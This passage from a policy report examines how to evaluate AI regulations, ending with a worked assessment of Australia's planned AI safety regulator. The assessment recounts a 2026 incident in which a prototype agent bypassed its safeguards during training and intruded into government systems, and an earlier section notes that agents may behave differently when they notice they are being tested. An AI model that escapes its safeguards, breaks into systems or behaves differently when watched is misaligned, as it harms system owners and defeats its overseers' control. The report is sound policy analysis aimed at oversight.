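| Laboratory experiment | Do people report more if late reports carry a fine? | Small payments and unfamiliar participants |
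| Simulation with language models | What loopholes does the text contain? | Simulated people may not behave like real ones |

Pilots tend to overstate a policy's effects. Nudges reported in academic journals raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points on average, while the trials that DellaVigna and Linos collected from the two nudge units raised it by 1.4. Most of the gap arose because journals prefer to publish striking results. But results also depend on who runs the programme. Tessa Bold and colleagues reported in 2018 that hiring extra teachers on short contracts raised Kenyan pupils' test scores when a charity managed the scheme but had no effect when the government did. A pilot of an AI rule should therefore use the staff, budget and powers that the regulator will have.

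With so few developers, a regulator would learn little from comparing companies that have a rule with companies that do not. It could instead assign individual evaluations at random, as the economists in Gujarat did with environmental audits. For example, it could plant known faults in test models, let developers choose the evaluators for a random half of the models, choose the evaluators for the other half itself, and count how many faults each group reports.

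Exercises are good at finding gaps in authority. In 2019 the US health department ran one called Crimson Contagion, in which federal agencies and a dozen states responded to an imaginary influenza pandemic. Participants were unsure which agency was in charge, and the government lacked money and supplies. COVID-19 arrived a few months later, before anyone had fixed these problems. Ministers may not act on what an exercise reveals. Exercises also don't show how a company would behave with billions of dollars at risk, although paying some participants to evade the rules would make them more realistic.

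Laboratory experiments isolate the effect of a rule better than any other method. Tucker and Duell (2017) note in *Experimental research design in the study of electoral systems* that researchers can almost never assign national electoral rules at random. In a laboratory, they can give volunteers different voting rules and pay them according to who wins. Many have done this to test whether people vote as Duverger's theory implies. Some researchers then look for the same behaviour outside the laboratory. For example, until France changed its voting schedule, people in some overseas territories voted after exit polls had revealed the mainland's result, so researchers could test whether knowing the result affected turnout. Laboratory experiments can show that an incentive works on people who understand it, but the effect is unlikely to be the same size for a company.

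### Simulated people

Language models are a cheaper substitute for volunteers. A designer can instruct them to act as developers, inspectors and ministers, then change the rules and run the scenario again. The results are worth relying on only if the models behave like the people they represent, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed.

In 2024 Luke Hewitt and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the effects found in 70 survey experiments on Americans, and its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the actual effects. A year later Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues presented Centaur, a language model trained on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of new participants better than psychologists' own models in almost every experiment.

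Attempts to imitate particular people have gone worse. In 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues gave language models detailed information about individual Americans and compared the resulting "digital twins" with the real people in 19 studies. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between a twin's answers and the person's was only about 0.2, and the twins' answers varied less than the people's. Yuan Gao and colleagues had models play a game that rewards players for asking for slightly less money than their opponent. Nearly all the models gave a different spread of answers from human players. Newer models may do better at both tasks.

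A match with human data shows that a simulation can reproduce behaviour in situations like those tested, but not that it will do so under a rule nobody has lived under. The model may also have been trained on reports of a published experiment, in which case the match is partly memorisation. The digital twins were weakest at capturing individual differences, so accuracy on average offers little assurance if one unusual company determines the result.

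Simulations are more trustworthy for finding loopholes. If a model playing a developer finds that training done by a subsidiary doesn't count towards the company's threshold, a lawyer can confirm this from the text, whether or not the model resembles a human executive. A hundred runs with different instructions could give the designer a long list of loopholes to close before the vote, though finding none would not show that the text has none.

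The problem of resemblance largely disappears if the rules govern AI agents themselves. Törnberg proposes placing populations of agents with the same models, tasks and resources under different rules, then comparing what they achieve and whether they stay within their limits. He has set up MoltJournal, a scientific journal for research agents, as an example of an institution that researchers could study this way. The journal has machine-readable rules and a public log of decisions. The proposal is sensible but has not yet produced comparative results. Agents may behave differently if they notice they are being tested, and findings about one generation of models may not apply to the next.

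### Recording the forecast

All this evidence is of little use later if nobody wrote down what the designers expected. In *Reshaping Institutions*, an earlier study of the Sierra Leone programme, Casey, Glennerster and Miguel (2011) chose the outcomes and the method of analysis before looking at the data. They then showed that without this plan they could have wrongly concluded either that the programme had a positive effect on institutions or that it had a negative one. A recorded forecast also helps answer critics who claim in hindsight that they expected the result. The Social Science Prediction Platform quotes a researcher on how easily people say "we never thought that would work" after a disappointing result.

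Fraas and colleagues similarly advise agencies to decide at the time of adoption what they will measure, how they will analyse it and what data they need. For an AI body, the designers can do this in six steps:

1. **Name the outcome.** Make separate forecasts for the direct effect, the main behavioural responses and the distant goal. Describe each so precisely that two people who disagree about the policy would record the same result.
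2. **Measure the baseline.** Record the current level and the recent trend, and estimate what would happen without the new body.
3. **Set the date.** Choose one early date for behavioural responses and a later one to see whether they last.
4. **Collect probabilities.** Ask 20 or 30 people, including some who have run a regulator and some who oppose this one. Let them answer separately before they discuss it, then average their answers.
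5. **Say what would count as failure.** Include missing data, or the regulator could avoid failing by not measuring.
6. **Publish the record before the vote.** Put any later change next to the original forecast, with its date and the reason.

DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020) found in *Forecasting the Results of Experiments* that the format of the questions hardly affected people's answers, except that they gave higher forecasts when the slider had a wider range. Asking people to type a number avoids this.

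Here is what one entry might look like for New York's law. The figures are invented.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Of the serious incidents in 2027 that become public, the share that developers had reported to DIGIT within 72 hours |
| Baseline | The share of publicly known incidents in 2026 that developers disclosed to anyone within 72 hours |
| Date | 30 June 2028, so that late discoveries count |
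| Forecast | At least 80 per cent |
| Probability | 60 per cent |
| Failure | Less than 80 per cent, or the state does not release the dates of the reports |

This outcome is better than the total number of reports, which can rise while incidents fall. It still misses incidents that never become public, so the record should include a second measure, such as the results of surprise inspections.

When the date arrives, a Brier score measures how good the forecast was. The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60 per cent scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not. Someone who always forecasts 50 per cent scores 0.25.

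One score is almost no evidence of a forecaster's skill, but scores on 20 or 30 forecasts about different parts of the design start to show which forecasters are more reliable. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, a test with more than 2,400 forecasters and 261 world events, found that prediction markets beat a simple average of people's forecasts, but that averages giving more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records beat the markets. A government that keeps scores can weight forecasts the same way for its next AI law. The national auditor would be well suited to keep the scores, since officials who promised too much have an incentive to lose them.

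## A worked assessment of Australia's planned AI safety regulator

Australia's parliament has not yet received a bill for the AI safety regulator that Anthony Albanese announced on 10 November 2026, so the government still has time to record its forecasts and change the design.

### The breach and the plan

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with figures on Australia's universal health insurance. CNA's *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) describes the model as a prototype that bypassed its safeguards during training. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), which relies largely on the Guardian and Reuters, the agent reached three other systems that month. OpenAI knew by August but told the government only in mid-September, in a five-paragraph email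 to a public inbox. Albanese said the agent seemed to have obtained no personal details. According to ABC News, it is unclear whether the agent's actions broke any Australian law.

The government ordered a rapid review, accepted all 18 of its recommendations and published them without the findings. It then proposed six duties for companies that develop frontier AI:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
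- identify and manage serious risks
- notify the government rapidly of incidents, including "misaligned" behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to new standards as the technology changes

Much of the plan remains undecided. The government has promised "significant penalties" without naming a figure, and "rapid" notification without a deadline. It defines frontier AI as the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge, which is too vague for a company to know whether the law applies to it. The government plans to introduce the bill in 2027, but EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) notes that the government has set no date. News reports of the plan mention no budget, no procedure for appointing the regulator's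 head and no power to halt a training run.

The review's proposals were also more tentative than the prime minister's. It recommended that the government "consider" mandatory reporting and explore criminal penalties, including an offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. When a reporter asked whether the June breach would have violated the proposed laws, Albanese did not answer directly.

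### From a duty to report to fewer incidents

The government presumably wants serious incidents to become rarer. The notification duty could contribute through the following chain.

| Link | Kind | Who could break it | Closest historical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law requires notification | Direct, once in force | Ministers who delay, or drafters who leave out unreleased models | European electoral reforms, which usually changed proportionality as intended |
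| Companies detect and report incidents | Behavioural | Developers with poor monitoring or a fear of prosecution | Australia's data-breach scheme |
| The regulator acts in time | Behavioural | Ministers who underfund it, or companies that withhold information | Australian privacy enforcement and the EU AI Office |
| Serious incidents become rarer | Distant | Developers who report problems without fixing the causes | Aviation safety reporting |

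**The law.** Australia has been slow to legislate on AI. In November 2024, a Senate committee's *Final report* (Parliament of Australia, 2024) recommended a dedicated law for high-risk uses of AI. The government did not respond until 1 April 2026 (Australian Government, 2026), 16 months later, although the Senate expects a response within three months. *Keep Australians safe* (Australian Government) sets out the government's preference for updating existing laws and adding targeted ones.

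The prospects are better now. *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws*, a 2026 note by the journalist cmwlsn, shows that the government's proposed national standards already included such reporting by 18 September. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that OpenAI also supports a mandatory scheme.

The larger danger is that the law won't cover the kind of incident that prompted it. If Australia copied the EU's general exemption for testing before release, the duty to notify might not apply to a breach by a prototype. The proposed security controls cover all stages of development, and the duty to notify should explicitly do the same in the bill.

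**Detection and reporting.** OpenAI took at least six weeks to discover the June breach, then waited between two and six weeks to report it. A 72-hour deadline that started when the company became aware of the breach would have shortened only the second delay. It could also reward poor monitoring, because a company wouldn't have to report an incident until it noticed it.

Companies report more data breaches when the law requires it. Australia made organisations report serious breaches from February 2018. Its privacy commissioner received 964 notifications in the year from that April, about eight times as many as in the previous year under a voluntary scheme. But nobody knows what share of breaches those reports covered. An organisation that loses customers' data may also expect the customers to find out. An AI developer, though, may be the only one who knows what its agent did, and Australia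 learned of the June breach from OpenAI.

The criminal offence could make reporting less likely, since a company that reports an incident might be giving prosecutors evidence against itself. The AI researcher Toby Walsh argues for criminal liability because these companies are too rich for fines to hurt them. He may be right about fines, but other industries have got more reports by protecting the people who make them. In 2001 Denmark introduced confidential reporting for air traffic controllers and gave those who reported broad protection from punishment. Reports rose from 15 the previous year to 980.

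The rapid review suggested similar protection, modelled on Australia's "limited use" rules, which restrict how officials can use what a company tells the government's cyber agencies about an attack. The two ideas are compatible if the law protects prompt, honest reports and reserves its harshest penalties for concealment.

**Timely action.** After a report, the regulator might warn other likely targets, demand the agent's logs or tell the developer to stop a model. If an agent is loose in government systems, the regulator has to act within hours or days. Penalties take much longer. An Australian court first imposed a civil penalty under the Privacy Act in October 2025, when it ordered Australian Clinical Labs to pay A$5.8 million over a breach in February 2022. Part of the penalty was for assessing the breach badly and notifying the commissioner late.

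The regulator could issue a warning quickly even if a court case would be slow, but it would need technical staff who can understand the report. It could borrow some from the Australian AI Safety Institute, which the government said would start work in early 2026, according to MLex's *New AI safety institute to respond to risks, harms, Australian government says* (2025). The EU AI Office's experience suggests that hiring enough technical staff will be difficult.

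**Fewer serious incidents.** Aviation shows how reports can prevent accidents. In December 1974 an airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly escaped, but that airline had warned only its own pilots. The United States then set up a national reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976 so that pilots do not have to report their mistakes to the agency that can suspend their licences.

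Flying became much safer over the following decades, but better instruments and training also contributed, so the effect of reporting alone is unknown. Reporting may have a smaller effect in AI. Lessons about an aircraft type stay useful for the decades it is in service, whereas AI developers replace their models within months, so a lesson will last only if it concerns something that persists across models, such as how developers isolate them during tests.

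### Multiplying the links

For illustration, the success rates of direct and behavioural effects in the European electoral reforms can stand in for the missing probabilities. Using 0.85 for the law and 0.52 for each later link gives

0.85 × 0.52 × 0.52 × 0.52 ≈ 0.12

If each later link had a probability of 0.8 instead, the result would be

0.85 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.44

Even the more hopeful chain would probably fail.

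The figures of 0.85 and 0.52 come from electoral reform and don't measure how AI companies behave, and 0.8 is a more hopeful assumption, so neither result is an estimate for Australia. Each later probability is conditional on the links before it. The number for timely action, for instance, should be the chance that the regulator acts in time given that the law is in force and companies are reporting. Using the overall chance of timely action instead would count earlier failures twice.

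With the lower figures, making the law certain would raise the result only from 0.12 to 0.14, while raising any one of the later links from 0.52 to 0.8 would bring it to 0.18. The government will probably spend most of 2027 on the text of the bill, but staffing and access to information may do more for the regulator's chances of success.

A product of 0.12 would be the chance that this particular chain works, not the chance that incidents become rarer, because companies may improve for other reasons. OpenAI, for example, says it has already added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model misuses the internet. If incidents fall in 2028, people could credit the new law for changes that companies had already made because of the embarrassment of 2026.

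### Predicted effects

The forecasts below assume that parliament passes a law close to the announced plan. The years run from the day the notification duty begins. The percentages are judgements based on the evidence above, and the government could replace them with averaged forecasts from a wider group before the vote.

| Effect | Direction | Confidence | Reason | Test after one year | Test after three years |
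|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported to the government | Up | High (90%) | Silence becomes unlawful, and data-breach reports rose under a similar duty | More reports than in the year before the duty | Annual reports still above that level |
| Delay between a company's discovery and its report | Down | High (85%) | Meeting a deadline is cheap, and lawyers will watch it | At least 80% of known serious incidents reported on time | Same share, confirmed from company logs |
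| Delay between an incident and its discovery | Down | Low (55%) | Notification alone does not require better monitoring | Median below six weeks | Median below one week |
| Fast action on serious reports | Up | Low (45%) | Technical staff are scarce and most developers are abroad | A recorded decision within three days on 80% of serious reports | Same share, with at least one binding order obeyed |
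| Serious incidents | Down | Low (30%) | Every earlier step must work, and models keep changing | None, because one year's count is too noisy | Fewer serious failures in repeated tests of company safeguards than at the start |
| Models that companies release late or not at all in Australia | Up | Low (35%) | Australia is a small market, but other places have similar rules | Compare release dates with those in Canada | At least three major models missing for six months or more |

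The first two effects follow closely from the legal duty and should appear quickly. If they don't, the government will have little reason to expect the later effects in the chain. The test for serious incidents uses repeated trials of company safeguards instead of a count of reports. The first trials would have to take place before the duty begins, to provide a baseline. Perhaps the AI Safety Institute could run them under voluntary agreements.

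### Three changes to the design

**Guaranteed access to information** would help most, because it strengthens both reporting and timely action. Companies would have to keep agents' logs for a fixed period and hand them over within a day of a request, and the regulator could inspect monitoring systems without waiting for an incident. This would partly make up for companies not looking for problems themselves. In October, a bipartisan parliamentary committee went further and recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists statutory access to models and independent verification of safety claims among ten gaps in British rules.

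Access would also have the biggest drawbacks of the three changes. Logs can contain trade secrets and users' private data, so the regulator would become a target for hackers. Experts who work inside a company may come to share its outlook. Foreign companies may also resist. Australia's eSafety Commissioner, who has regulated online safety since 2015, imposed a A$610,500 fine on X in October 2023 for failing to properly answer questions about child abuse material. X fought the case in court and lost its appeal in July 2025. The Australian committee proposed that companies be allowed to train models in the country's data centres only if they give security agencies early access, but a company can avoid that condition by training elsewhere. Threatening to bar companies from selling to Australians would put more pressure on them, but carrying out the threat would deprive Australian customers of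 the product.

**Default appointments** would make timely action more likely. To follow the start-up checklist, the law could make the director of the AI Safety Institute acting head, with full powers, if ministers have not filled the post within 90 days. This would cost almost nothing, but the benefit is probably small. Australian ministers can usually appoint a regulator without a special majority in parliament, so a deadlock like Tunisia's is unlikely. They are more likely to neglect the appointment. Making the institute's director acting head might also damage the institute's relations with developers, who may share less with its testers if its director can fine them.

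**A review with a set date** would mainly strengthen the law itself, by correcting definitions and deadlines that work badly. Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 is a useful precedent. It required an independent review, which reported in October 2024 and recommended a digital duty of care. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) includes that review in the background to the bill that would create such a duty. The review led to proposed legislation, but two years later the bill was still before parliament, and AI can change a lot in that time.

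An AI law could require an outside panel to report two years after the duties begin and the government to respond within six months. The parliamentary committee's final report, which Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* summarises, recommends a permanent committee to monitor AI alongside the regulator. That permanent committee could press ministers for the response. The main drawback is that companies would lobby the reviewers and might delay investing in compliance until they knew the outcome. Two years may also be too short to judge anything beyond reporting and the regulator's speed.

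If the government adopts only one change, it should be access to information. Default appointments are easy enough to add as well. The review can correct the other two, but only if the regulator has collected the data.

### The case for acting anyway

The best argument for creating the regulator, even though it will probably miss its main goal, is that a small chance of preventing a very large harm can justify a modest cost. Suppose the law costs A$20 million a year in total and has a 12 per cent chance each year of preventing one serious incident. The expected benefit exceeds the cost if such an incident would cause more than about A$167 million in damage. The June breach caused far less damage than that, but an agent that disabled a hospital network or a bank could easily cause more.

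The law can also be useful if some steps in the chain fail. If a company reports a breach within three days, the victim can secure its systems and look for other damage, even if the total number of incidents never falls. With the borrowed figures, the chance that the law is in force and companies report is 0.85 × 0.52, or about 0.44, nearly four times the chance that every step succeeds.

Waiting also has drawbacks. With no duty to report in place, Australia didn't hear about an intrusion into its own systems for almost three months. Further delay would bring better evidence only if someone collected it, and companies will provide little if they don't have to report incidents. Callander's model of a race between policymakers and a growing industry also counts against waiting.

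This argument has limits. A weak regulator might reassure the public without making anyone safer, and ministers may feel that creating one has dealt with the problem. The argument also applies much better to measures that are cheap and easy to reverse. A duty to notify is one such measure, and parliament could tighten or repeal it after the review. A criminal offence that leads companies to hide incidents would be harder to correct, because the hidden incidents would be the evidence that it had failed. Australia could therefore start with notification, access to logs and protection for honest reports, and decide on the offence once it can compare companies' reports with their logs.
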